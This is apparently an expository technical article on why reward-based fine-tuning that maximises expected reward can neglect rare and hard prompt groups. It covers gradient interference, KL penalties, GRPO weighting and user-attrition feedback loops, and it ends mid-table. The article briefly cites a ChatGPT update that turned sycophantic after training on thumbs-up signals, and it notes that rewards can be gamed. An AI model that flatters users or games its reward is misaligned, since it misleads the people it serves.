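# Why fine-tuning on expected reward can fail rare and hard prompts

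## Logged rewards, prompt groups and the expected-reward objective

Reward-based fine-tuning is a late stage in training generative models, which produce text or images on request. A model first learns from a very large body of existing text or images. Its developers then collect outputs, give each one a score (the reward), and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They usually aim to raise the average reward, which can go up even while the model improves little or gets worse on some kinds of request. Requests that are rare in the training records and requests that the model seldom answers well are especially at risk.

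### A writing assistant and its records

Suppose a user asks the writing assistant in a word processor to draft a polite refusal of an invitation, then rates the draft thumbs up or thumbs down. The company stores the request, the draft and the rating. After some months it has many of these triples and can fine-tune the assistant on them.

The reward can also come from a user's edits instead of a click. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) uses logs in which users correct the assistant's draft. The draft's edit distance is roughly the number of small changes that turn it into the version the user kept. The negative of this distance can serve as the reward, so a draft that the user leaves alone gets the highest possible reward, zero.

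Companies already use user reactions to train commercial models. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, an account of a ChatGPT update that went wrong in April 2025, describes an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta used reactions from production to train a reward model, a second network that predicts whether a reply will receive a "Love" reaction. Meta then used the predictions as one of several rewards, and Love reactions rose by 28% in live tests. That figure is for all requests combined, so it doesn't show which requests got better replies or whether any got worse ones.

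A *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible output $y$ a probability, given the prompt $x$. *Logged reward data* are a fixed set of records $(x_i, y_i, r_i)$, each with a prompt, an output and the reward that output received. The *logging policy* $\pi_0$ is the model or system that produced those outputs. The *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before fine-tuning. In Misra and colleagues' setup, the logging policy is the reference model. The two may differ in a product that has gone through several versions, because the logs can come from an older model than the one about to be tuned.

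Logs record the reward only for the output that the user saw. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example outside text generation, in which a pharmacy system has records of patients, the hour at which each got a reminder, and whether the patient then picked up the prescription. For a patient who got the message at nine, the records cannot show what a message at six would have done. In training on *fresh* outputs, the current policy generates new outputs at every round, and a program or a reward model scores them immediately. Much of the evidence about rare and hard prompts comes from fresh training, and those results may not hold for training on logs.

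A *prompt group* is a set of prompts that share a topic, task type, language, user population or level of difficulty. For the writing assistant, the groups might be requests for emails, reports and grant applications.

### Expected reward as a sum over groups

The expected reward $J$ is the reward averaged over the prompts in the data and over the outputs that the policy gives to each prompt:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

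Now sort the prompts into groups so that each prompt falls into exactly one. Let $w_g$ be the share of group $g$ in the data and $J_g$ the group reward, the same average computed on that group alone. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_g w_g\, J_g(\pi), \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1.$$

Suppose emails make up 90% of the assistant's records and have an average reward of 0.80, reports make up 8% and average 0.60, and grant applications make up 2% and average 0.30. Then $J = 0.720 + 0.048 + 0.006 = 0.774$, of which grant applications contribute 0.006.

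Usually nobody chose these weights. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) make this point about hospital data in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, where a patient group's share reflects how often doctors happened to order a certain combination of tests, and can shift as practice changes. (They study supervised learning on medical records, without logged rewards or fresh outputs, but the average loss they start from has the same form as $J$.) The writing assistant's shares likewise depend on who used the product while the log was running.

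Fine-tuning moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in small steps, each in the direction that raises $J$ fastest. Since $J$ is a weighted sum, so is its gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_g w_g\, \nabla_\theta J_g.$$

Each prompt group has a gradient, the direction in parameter space that would raise its expected reward fastest, and the training step follows the average of these gradients, weighted by group share. Within a group, the step pushes up each output's probability in proportion to the reward it earned. Because the probabilities of all outputs to a prompt sum to one, an output with a below-average reward tends to become less likely even if its reward is positive. The step helps every group when their gradients agree, but when they conflict, it can lower the expected reward of a group whose weighted gradient is small.

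### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Chasing reward without restraint can wreck a model, since rewards are imperfect measures of what people want. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for distance from the reference model:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

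KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over outputs of the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He also notes that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty, partly because rewards based on checking the answer to a maths problem, for example, are harder to game.

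This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

We get the optimal policy $\pi^*$ by multiplying each output's probability under the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and dividing by $Z(x)$ so that the results add up to one. To prove that $\pi^*$ is optimal, we fix one prompt, solve this formula for $r$, and substitute the result into the objective, which gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

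Suppose the assistant has three possible drafts for a prompt, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, and let $\beta = 0.5$. The multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The best draft's probability more than triples but is still only the second highest, because it started so low. A draft with reference probability zero would stay at zero whatever its reward.

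*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and to control theory of the 2000s, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference model as a prior belief about good outputs and the reward as the evidence that updates it.

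*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) states in its proof that the objective is an average of separate problems, one for each prompt, so solving each one solves the whole. The solution $\pi^*$ does not depend on the group share $w_g$, so it is the same whether a prompt appears once in a million records or daily. Any harm from rarity must therefore come from what this ideal solution leaves out, chiefly that all prompts share one set of parameters and that the records are finite. Difficulty does affect the solution, because the formula for $\pi^*$ includes the reference probability of a good answer.

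How close real training comes to the ideal is open to dispute. In *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) train on logged conversations, and one of their results requires a single setting of the parameters to be best for every prompt. They expect this to hold, or nearly hold, for a model as flexible as a large language model. But even if such a setting exists, a limited number of training steps on lopsided data may not reach it.

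### Four ways to raise the reward

Reward-weighted fine-tuning is the most direct method for logs. It is ordinary supervised training on the logged outputs with each record weighted by its reward, so it maximises the average of $r_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$. Mukherjee and colleagues justify it with an inequality. If $u = \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the logging policy, the new policy's expected reward is the logged average of $u\,r$. Since $u \ge 1 + \log u$, the weighted objective plus a constant is at most this expected reward, provided that rewards are not negative. The two are equal when the new policy matches the logging policy, so a policy that scores better than the logging policy on the weighted objective also earns a higher expected reward. This guarantee applies to the average, and extends to a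 single group only if that group's part of the weighted objective increases. The bound also loosens quickly, since at $u = 10$, $1 + \log u$ is only 3.3.

Rejection sampling keeps only the good outputs and runs ordinary supervised training on them. In Lambert's description, the current model writes several new outputs per prompt and a reward model ranks them. The equivalent for logged data is to filter the log by its ratings. Mukherjee and colleagues regard such filtering as a cruder kind of weighting, with the reward reduced to yes or no. The selection rule affects how many records each prompt gets, as Lambert shows with an example of five prompts and four outputs each. Keeping the best output for each prompt gives every prompt one record, but keeping the five best outputs overall gives one prompt two records and another none, because the best output for the omitted prompt scored only 0.6.

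Policy gradient methods follow $\nabla_\theta J$ itself, using fresh samples. The policy generates a batch of outputs, a scorer rates them, and a parameter update makes high-reward outputs more likely. The policy must then generate a new batch, because the old one no longer represents it. Developers usually subtract a baseline, such as the batch's average reward, which makes the steps less noisy without changing their expected direction. They can use logged samples instead of fresh ones if they multiply each reward by the ratio $u$ as a correction. These ratios can become very large, so developers commonly clip them.

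Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a policy gradient method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Each answer's score is its reward minus this mean, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two answers out of eight are correct, with reward 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, each correct one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. These groups of answers are different from prompt groups. A log with one draft per prompt has no other answers to compare that draft with, so GRPO in its usual form needs fresh outputs. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a study of training on fresh outputs, points out that GRPO in effect gives most weight to prompts with an intermediate success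 rate, the probability that one sampled answer is correct.

### What it means for a group to lose out

People can mean different things when they say that fine-tuning "hurt" a group. The invented figures below are for a writing assistant before and after tuning. The "alone" column shows the reward the same model could reach if the developers tuned it only for that group.

| Prompt group | Before | After | Change | Alone | Shortfall |
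|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Legal letters | 0.10 | 0.28 | +0.18 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Meeting minutes | 0.70 | 0.72 | +0.02 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Poems | 0.65 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Letters in Welsh | 0.40 | 0.55 | +0.15 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Legal letters have the lowest final reward, but tuning improved them almost as much as it improved emails. Meeting minutes improved much less than emails, mostly because they had little room to improve. The reward on poems fell. Welsh letters improved by a respectable amount but are still the furthest below the reward the model could have reached on them. This shortfall would not show up in an evaluation that reports only final rewards, where the legal letters would look like the problem.

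Guo and colleagues track the difference between two groups' rewards. In their pharmacy records, women picked up prescriptions more often than men, and a policy tuned for the overall pickup rate widened that difference. Both groups can gain while the gap widens, so a wider gap alone doesn't mean that either group's reward fell.

The shortfall has the best theoretical support. Konti and colleagues use a version called excess loss, which is a group's loss minus the lowest loss that the model class can reach for that group. They prove that two groups drawn from the same population can have different lowest losses just because doctors ran more tests on one of them, so a high loss may only mean that a group is hard to predict. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022), a theoretical work on supervised learning, constructs one noiseless and one noisy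 data distribution. Choosing the model with the lowest worst-case loss gives a worst-case shortfall of 0.21, while choosing the model with the lowest worst-case shortfall gives 0.03.

Subtracting each group's best reachable reward from $J_g$ shifts the average $J$ by a constant, so the same policy maximizes it. The subtraction matters when someone audits individual groups or trains for the worst group.

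A group's shortfall is harder to measure than its reward because nobody knows the best reachable value in advance. The obvious way to estimate that value is a separate training run on the group's own records, but a small group has little data for such a run. Konti and colleagues observe that a group with few patients may not be able to learn a good model alone. Joint training can then outperform the separate run, making the estimated shortfall negative even though the group could do far better with more data.

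### Rare, hard, or in disagreement

A *rare group* has a small share of the training records. A *hard group* is one on which the model seldom earns a high reward before fine-tuning. A group can be rare but easy, like thank-you notes to a beekeeper, or common but hard, like requests to cut a long report to one page without losing anything important. Rarity and difficulty often coincide, since a model that has seen little Welsh will usually write it badly, and some authors treat them as the same thing. *iADD* (2026), a paper on tuning image generators, labels as "Rare" the quarter of prompts on which the untuned model earned the lowest reward, which measures difficulty rather than how often those prompts occur. The remedies also differ, because more records of the same kind address rarity but do little for a hard group if nearly all of the new records hold failures.

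Disagreement between users is a separate problem. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, who train on logged comparisons between pairs of outputs, attribute gaps between groups either to imbalanced data or to some groups being harder to learn. They also treat a case in which different groups send the same prompt and prefer different answers. (Group Robust Preference Optimization has the same initials as GRPO and is an unrelated method.)

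Suppose 70% of the people who ask for a refusal letter want it formal and 30% want it casual, and each gives a reward of 1 for the preferred style and 0 for the other. If the policy cannot tell the users apart, a formal letter averages a reward of 0.7 and a casual one 0.3. The penalised solution then multiplies the odds of a formal letter by $\exp(0.4/\beta)$, which is about 55 at $\beta = 0.1$. If the odds start even, casual letters fall to under 2% of outputs. Almost every user who wants a casual letter gets a formal one, even though neither style is difficult, 30% is not rare, and the training has fully optimised its objective. Ramesh and colleagues add a description of the user's group to the prompt, which splits it into two prompts, each with its own best answer. This requires the developers to know which group the user belongs to.

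## Why rare prompts can lose

A small share of the records does a prompt group no harm if one policy is best for every prompt and training finds that policy. Kallus (2019), in *More Efficient Policy Learning via Optimal Retargeting*, proves this for logged data in which each record holds a context, an action and its outcome. For a language model, the contexts are prompts and the actions are outputs. Give every prompt $x$ a positive weight $w(x)$ and maximise

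$$V(\pi; w) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,w(x)\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\mu(x,y)\Big],$$

where $\mu(x,y)$ is the average reward of output $y$ to prompt $x$. As with the penalised objective, each prompt is a separate problem, so the policies that maximise $V$ are those that always give a best output, whatever the weights. Kallus even exploits this freedom, choosing the weights that make the rewards easiest to estimate.

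Supervised learning has a similar result. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains that ordinary maximum-likelihood training needs no correction for over-represented inputs when the model class contains the true function, but the correction can matter otherwise.

The weights must be above zero. A group that is missing from the records adds nothing to $V$, so the policy's responses to that group don't affect the objective. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that training reaches the optimum under a similar assumption, that every state has a positive starting probability.

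Rarity can therefore matter only if no single setting of the shared parameters is best for every prompt, if training stops too early, or if the rare group has too few records to show which outputs are good. Kallus also proves the result for a finite sample of prompts, but he assumes that the learner knows the average reward of every possible output. A log contains only one noisy reward for one output.

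### When every prompt gets the same style

Suppose the writing assistant can write in style A or style B and must use the same style for every prompt. The rewards are:

| | Share | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common group | 90% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Rare group | 10% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Average | | 0.92 | 0.63 |

Style A has the higher average reward, so the rare group gets 0.2 where 0.9 was available. Mixing the styles at random doesn't raise the average, because each switch from A to B lowers the expected reward by 0.29. A penalty for diverging from the reference model helps only slightly. If the reference model uses each style half the time and $\beta = 0.1$, the tuned policy uses A about 95% of the time and the rare group's expected reward is 0.24.

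More records from the rare group would not help unless there were a lot of them. If its share is $s$, style A earns $1 - 0.8s$ on average and style B earns $0.6 + 0.3s$, so A wins until $s$ reaches 4/11, or about 36%. Doubling the rare group's share from 10% to 20% would change nothing. Above 36%, the policy switches to B and the other group drops from 1.0 to 0.6. (Training for the worst-off group would favour B more strongly.)

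If the policy can tell the groups apart, it uses A for one and B for the other and earns rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. The average rises to 0.99, so maximising expected reward favours separating the groups. The policy can't separate them when the prompt gives no hint of the group, as with the refusal letters. Even when there is a hint, the policy may not have learned to respond to it early in training.

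Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) argue in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* that GRPO adds its own bias towards common preferences. Their version also trains on fresh outputs, but each answer's baseline is the average past reward for users with similar tastes, instead of the average reward of other answers to the same prompt. It chose the next film from four candidates with 65.77% accuracy, compared with 63.79% for ordinary GRPO. Those figures cover all users together, so they don't show whether accuracy improved for people with rare tastes.

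### Interference and transfer

Most models are less restricted than the one with a single style. They can learn to treat the groups differently, but a change to a shared parameter affects both. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, measure the conflict by the cosine of the angle between the groups' gradients:

$$\rho = \frac{\langle g_c, g_r\rangle}{\|g_c\|\,\|g_r\|}.$$

Here $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of expected reward for the common and rare groups. A negative $\rho$ means interference: a step that helps one group hurts the other. A positive $\rho$ means transfer, where a step that helps one group also helps the other. When $\rho$ is zero, a step for one group does not affect the other.

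The group shares determine how much this matters. If $w_c$ and $w_r$ are the shares and $\eta$ is the step size, a small step along the average gradient changes the rare group's reward by about

$$\Delta J_r \approx \eta\,\big(w_r\,\|g_r\|^2 + w_c\,\rho\,\|g_c\|\,\|g_r\|\big).$$

The first term comes from the rare group's own records and the second from the common group's. Suppose the common group's share is 90%, the rare group's is 10%, and their gradients are equally long. At $\rho = 0.5$, the bracket is proportional to $0.10 + 0.45$, so the rare group improves 5.5 times as fast as it would from its own records alone. At $\rho = -0.5$, it is proportional to $0.10 - 0.45$, so the rare group gets worse, as it does whenever $\rho$ is below $-1/9$. With equal shares, the two terms would cancel only if the gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions. The other group's gradient therefore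 affects a rare group more than a common one, whether it helps or hurts.

Schaul and colleagues study a small example with two contexts and two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in the first context, action 2 earns 1 in the second, and the wrong action earns nothing. Each context has its own parameter, but a third parameter makes action 1 more likely in both. Raising it helps in the first context and hurts in the second, and $\rho$ is $-1/2$ for every setting of the parameters. The policy can still learn both contexts perfectly by using their separate parameters. The conflict slows learning in one context but doesn't change the optimum, so it does lasting harm only if training stops too soon. In the example with a single style, by contrast, more training would not have helped.

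Schaul and colleagues also compare fresh training with training on fixed targets. In fresh training, the neglected context produces few correct actions to learn from, so progress can almost stop. These plateaus disappear when they train on the correct action directly, or on actions from a uniformly random policy, but $\rho$ stays at $-1/2$. The interference should therefore carry over to logged reward data. The plateaus are largely a problem of fresh training, because a log still contains good grant applications even when the current policy writes bad ones.

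### How much language-model tasks interfere

In *POPE* (2026), Qu, Setlur and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters on fresh answers to two maths problems, one easy and one hard. When the easy problem was unrelated to the hard one, the model learned the hard one much more slowly than when it trained on that problem alone. A related easy problem of about the same difficulty did much less harm and may have helped. (Learning was slightly faster than on the hard problem alone according to the paper's text, but slower according to a figure caption.) Neither problem was rare, so this is a fairly clean test of how similarity affects interference. In a larger experiment, Qu and colleagues mixed 256 easy problems with 256 hard ones, and the model ended up solving fewer of the hard ones than it did without the easy ones.

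Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, looked for interference across a training set of about 40,000 maths problems, again with fresh outputs. To first order, training on an answer $y$ to problem $x$ changes the log-probability of an answer $y'$ to another problem $x'$ by

$$\eta\,A(x,y)\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y\mid x),\ \nabla_\theta \log\pi(y'\mid x')\big\rangle,$$

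where $A$ is the answer's score relative to the baseline. As training went on, the updates increasingly lowered the probability of correct answers that the untuned model had written. Average accuracy rose, but after about 300 steps the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts fell below that of the untuned model. Some of the lost probability may have gone to other correct answers to the same problems, so the first measurement alone would not prove harm. The second is harder to explain away. For reward-weighted fine-tuning on logs, the formula holds with the logged reward in place of $A$.

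Training on logged outputs could cause more interference than training on fresh ones. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tuned a reasoning model on one task at a time (maths, science, logic or code) and tested it on the other three. GRPO on fresh outputs raised accuracy on the untrained tasks by 2.3 percentage points on average. Supervised training on fixed answers lowered it by 5.1 points, and supervised training on science cut logic accuracy from 31% to 10%. GRPO's parameter changes for different tasks were nearly orthogonal, with cosines of around 0.00001, while those from supervised training had absolute cosines of 0.1 or more.

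The baseline is part of the explanation. GRPO's scores for the answers to one prompt sum to zero, which cancels the component that all their gradients share. Reward-weighted fine-tuning on positive rewards doesn't cancel this component, and in that respect it is closer to supervised training. But Zhu and colleagues' supervised answers came from an outside source. Logged outputs that the model wrote itself should require smaller parameter changes, so they might do less damage.

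The contrast is also less stark in their experiments on mixed data, where supervised training on all four tasks together improved every one. The large losses came when the other tasks were absent, which is the case of zero weight that Kallus's theorem excludes. A product's log normally mixes tasks, so a rare group with at least some records is in a better position than the untrained tasks in this study. *DISCO Balances the Scales* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used fresh outputs to test the separate question of how much a skewed mixture hurts performance.

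Fresh outputs do not prevent interference either. In *ReSI-Math* (2026), researchers retrained a vision-language model on a single maths problem. Its successes on that problem rose from 11 to 16 out of 16, but its successes on a family of problems it had already mastered fell from 64 to 23 out of 64. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on chat and then maths, or the reverse, typically lowers performance on whichever came first, though maths declined less than chat. The near-right angles that Zhu and colleagues found are therefore not a general property of reinforcement learning.

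A group's influence depends on the length of its gradient as well as its share of the records. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, sampled tasks equally often in fresh training and still found large differences in gradient size. Simple arithmetic had a squared gradient up to 33 times as large as those of harder maths tasks, or about 5.7 times in length. If a rare group with 10% of the records had a gradient 5.7 times as long as the common group's, its share multiplied by its gradient length would be 0.57, against 0.90 for the common group. If the common group had the longer gradient, it would outweigh the rare one by about 51 to 1. The tasks with the largest gradients were often not the ones that improved most, so the imbalance did not simply direct training to where it was most useful.

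### Training time for a small group

Even without any interference, a rare group learns slowly. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, give a simple supervised model of this. Each group $k$ has its own parameter $u_k$, with a loss of $\tfrac12 u_k^2$, and training minimises the average loss weighted by the shares $w_k$. After $t$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\alpha$,

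$$u_k(t) = (1-\alpha w_k)^t\,u_k(0).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a group with 90% of the data covers 99% of the distance to its optimum in 2 steps. A group with 10% needs 44 steps, and one with 1% needs 459. For small shares, the number of steps is roughly proportional to $1/w_k$. A much larger step size wouldn't fix this, because the common group's parameter would overshoot.

The same dependence appears in reinforcement learning. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, study training with exact average gradients, which have no sampling noise. They prove that if every state has its own parameters, training reaches the optimum even when it weights the states wrongly, provided that every state keeps some weight. If each state also has a single best action, the remaining shortfall after $t$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/t$,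 and each state contributes in proportion to its weight in the objective divided by its weight in training. For single-turn prompts, this means that the shortfall on a prompt with training weight $w$ is proportional to $1/(w\,t)$, so a prompt with a tenth of the weight needs ten times as many steps to reach the same shortfall.

Language-model developers usually use Adam rather than plain gradient descent, though. Adam scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, which in Kunstner and colleagues' simple model largely cancels the effect of a group's share of the data. When they trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text, gradient descent made almost no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on all frequency groups. These were rare output words in supervised training, so the result only suggests that the same may hold for rare prompts. Adam also takes a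 single step for each parameter, shared by all groups, so when two groups' gradients for a parameter point in opposite directions, the larger total still determines the direction.

### When badly served users leave

A group's share can also change because of the training itself. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a service whose developers repeatedly retrain a supervised model on data from its current users. After each round, some users leave and new ones arrive:

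$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k.$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the expected number of users in group $k$, $R_k$ is the group's average loss, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. The function $\nu$ gives the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises.

In the example with two styles, suppose that 90 users from the common group and 10 from the rare group arrive each round, and that the fraction of each group that stays for the next round is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its reward. If everyone gets style A, the common group settles at 900 users and the rare group at about 24, so the rare group's share falls from 10% to 2.6%. If each group got its preferred style, the rare group would settle at about 71 users, or 7.4% of the total.

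This can happen even when two groups start out equal. Hashimoto and colleagues simulate two groups of the same size and a simple classifier that can serve both well. Random fluctuations make one group slightly smaller, so the next model fits the other group slightly better, and more users leave the smaller group. After 500 rounds, almost no data come from that group.

The loop is unstable only if helping one group hurts the other enough and users are sensitive enough to the loss. Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate this with a model that must choose one number to serve users at $-1$ and users at $+1$, with squared distance as the loss and $e^{-\text{loss}}$ as the fraction who stay. With equal groups, the best number is 0 and everyone has the same loss. But their measure of conflict between the groups is 4, above the stability limit of about 3.4, so any small imbalance grows until the model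 serves only one group. If one model were best for both groups, group shares would be harmless in a single round of training, and this source of instability would also disappear, because each group's gradient and the measure of conflict would be zero at the optimum.

The evidence from people comes from a text autocomplete test by Hashimoto and colleagues, who trained simple word-prediction models on different mixes of tweets in African-American and Standard American English. They asked 1,000 online workers to retype tweets using these models, rate their satisfaction and say whether they would keep using the system. With average-loss training, median satisfaction on the African-American English tweets was 3.7 out of 5, and about 70% of workers said they would continue. The workers did not choose which dialect to type, and the study did not observe them leaving a real product. The researchers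 simulated the later changes in group size from the workers' answers.

In reward-based fine-tuning, a low reward would take the place of a high loss. The loop applies best to a product like the writing assistant, where the company repeatedly trains on its own users' ratings and unhappy users can go elsewhere. The reward must also track what makes people stay, and a thumbs-up may do so only roughly. A group's share of the records depends on both how many of its members remain and how often they rate drafts. Annoyed users might stop rating, or they might rate more often to complain.

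Hashimoto and colleagues also assume that each round's model fully minimises the average loss on the latest data. A company would weaken the loop if it started each round from the same reference model and penalised distance from it, because the reference model keeps the abilities it already had that serve the shrinking group. Starting each round from the last tuned model would offer less protection. When a model is trained on a fixed set of maths problems, the problems' shares of the data stay where the developers set them, however badly the model does on some of them.

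## Why hard prompts learn slowly under expected reward

A model can improve slowly on a prompt, even one that is common in the training data, because it seldom answers it well. In the simplest case, a single prompt has a reward of 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, so its expected reward is the success rate $p$, the total probability of all correct outputs.

### The gradient for one prompt

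The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = \sum_{y\ \mathrm{correct}} \pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x) = p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\ \mathrm{correct}\big].$$

The expectation on the right is the average direction that makes correct outputs more likely. The factor $p$ appears because only correct outputs earn a reward, and they make up a fraction $p$ of the samples.

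The average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi$ over all outputs is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one. We can use this to rewrite the formula as

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p(1-p)\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi\,\big|\,\mathrm{correct}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi\,\big|\,\mathrm{wrong}\big]\Big).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.21 at a success rate of 30% and 0.0099 at 1%. If the difference in brackets has the same length for both prompts, the harder one's gradient is about 21 times shorter. The harder prompt therefore affects a training step as little as if it had 21 times fewer records. The factor is also small near $p=1$, but there is little reward left to gain there.

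### Outputs that all earn about the same

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a more general result for any reward between −1 and 1. Let $V(x)$ be the expected reward on prompt $x$ and $\sigma(x)$ the standard deviation of the reward across the model's outputs to it. Then

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma(x)\,\sigma(x)^{2/3},$$

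where $L$ is the output length in tokens and $\gamma(x)$ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the network's raw scores for the next token. The gradient therefore vanishes as the rewards become equal. To see why, subtract $V(x)$ from every reward, which leaves the gradient unchanged. If every output earns almost exactly $V(x)$, almost nothing remains to push the model in any direction.

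A prompt whose outputs all earn 0.3 has as small a gradient as one whose outputs all earn 0, because the level of the reward doesn't matter. For rewards of 0 and 1, where $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$, the exact formula implies a sharper drop in the gradient than the theorem's bound does. Between $p=0.5$ and $p=0.01$, $p(1-p)$ falls by a factor of 25, while the bound falls by a factor of 3.

The Adam optimiser, which helped with rare words in Kunstner and colleagues' experiments, does not solve this problem. It rescales the gradient of the whole batch, to which a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes very little.

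Razin and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on seven text-generation datasets, using a policy gradient method with newly generated outputs. In three of the datasets, the untuned model's rewards were low and hardly varied on many prompts. On NarrativeQA, where the model must answer a question about a passage, the untuned model often continued the passage instead. The correlation on this dataset between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's rewards and the later change in its average reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning, but only 0.05 for supervised training on reference answers. On ToTTo, where the model describes a table in one sentence, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.16.

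Reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10 on NarrativeQA, compared with 0.54 when a supervised phase came first. Raising the learning rate, sampling more randomly and adding a bonus for randomness all lowered the training reward. After a shorter supervised phase, with 1% of the prompts and 40% of the steps, reinforcement learning still reached 96% of the reward it achieved after the full phase.

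This comparison favours supervised training, which is given correct answers that reinforcement learning has to find by sampling. Razin and colleagues therefore built classification tasks with so few possible labels that they could compute the exact gradient. They first trained a model to spread its probability over several labels for each example, then rewarded a single label. When that label was not among the earlier ones, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time even with the exact gradient, so bad luck in sampling can't explain the failure. Supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward.

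### The same gradient with different weights

Several training methods differ mainly in how much they multiply each prompt's gradient. With 0/1 rewards and many samples per prompt, the average training step has the form

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,w(p)\,\nabla_\theta\, p\,\big].$$

Expected reward has $w(p)=1$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so $w(p)=1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, if we ignore clipping and the KL penalty. Maximum likelihood, which maximises the average of $\log p$, has $w(p)=1/p$.

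As noted earlier, GRPO favours prompts with intermediate success rates, even though its weight is largest when the success rate $p$ is near 0 or 1. The weight multiplies a gradient that is smallest near 0 and 1, and the product is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which peaks at $p=0.5$.

To see how much the weights matter, suppose that $p$ is the logistic function of a single parameter, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and that training follows the exact gradient continuously. Then

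$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = w(p)\,p(1-p).$$

Let $\ell$ be the value of $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$ at the starting success rate. Integrating from there to $p=0.5$ gives a training time of $2\ell + e^{\ell} - e^{-\ell}$ for expected reward, $2(e^{\ell/2}-e^{-\ell/2})$ for GRPO's weight, and $1+\ell-e^{-\ell}$ for maximum likelihood.

| Objective | Weight $w(p)$ | Time from 0.01 to 0.5 | Time from 0.3 to 0.5 | Ratio |
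|---|---|---|---|---|
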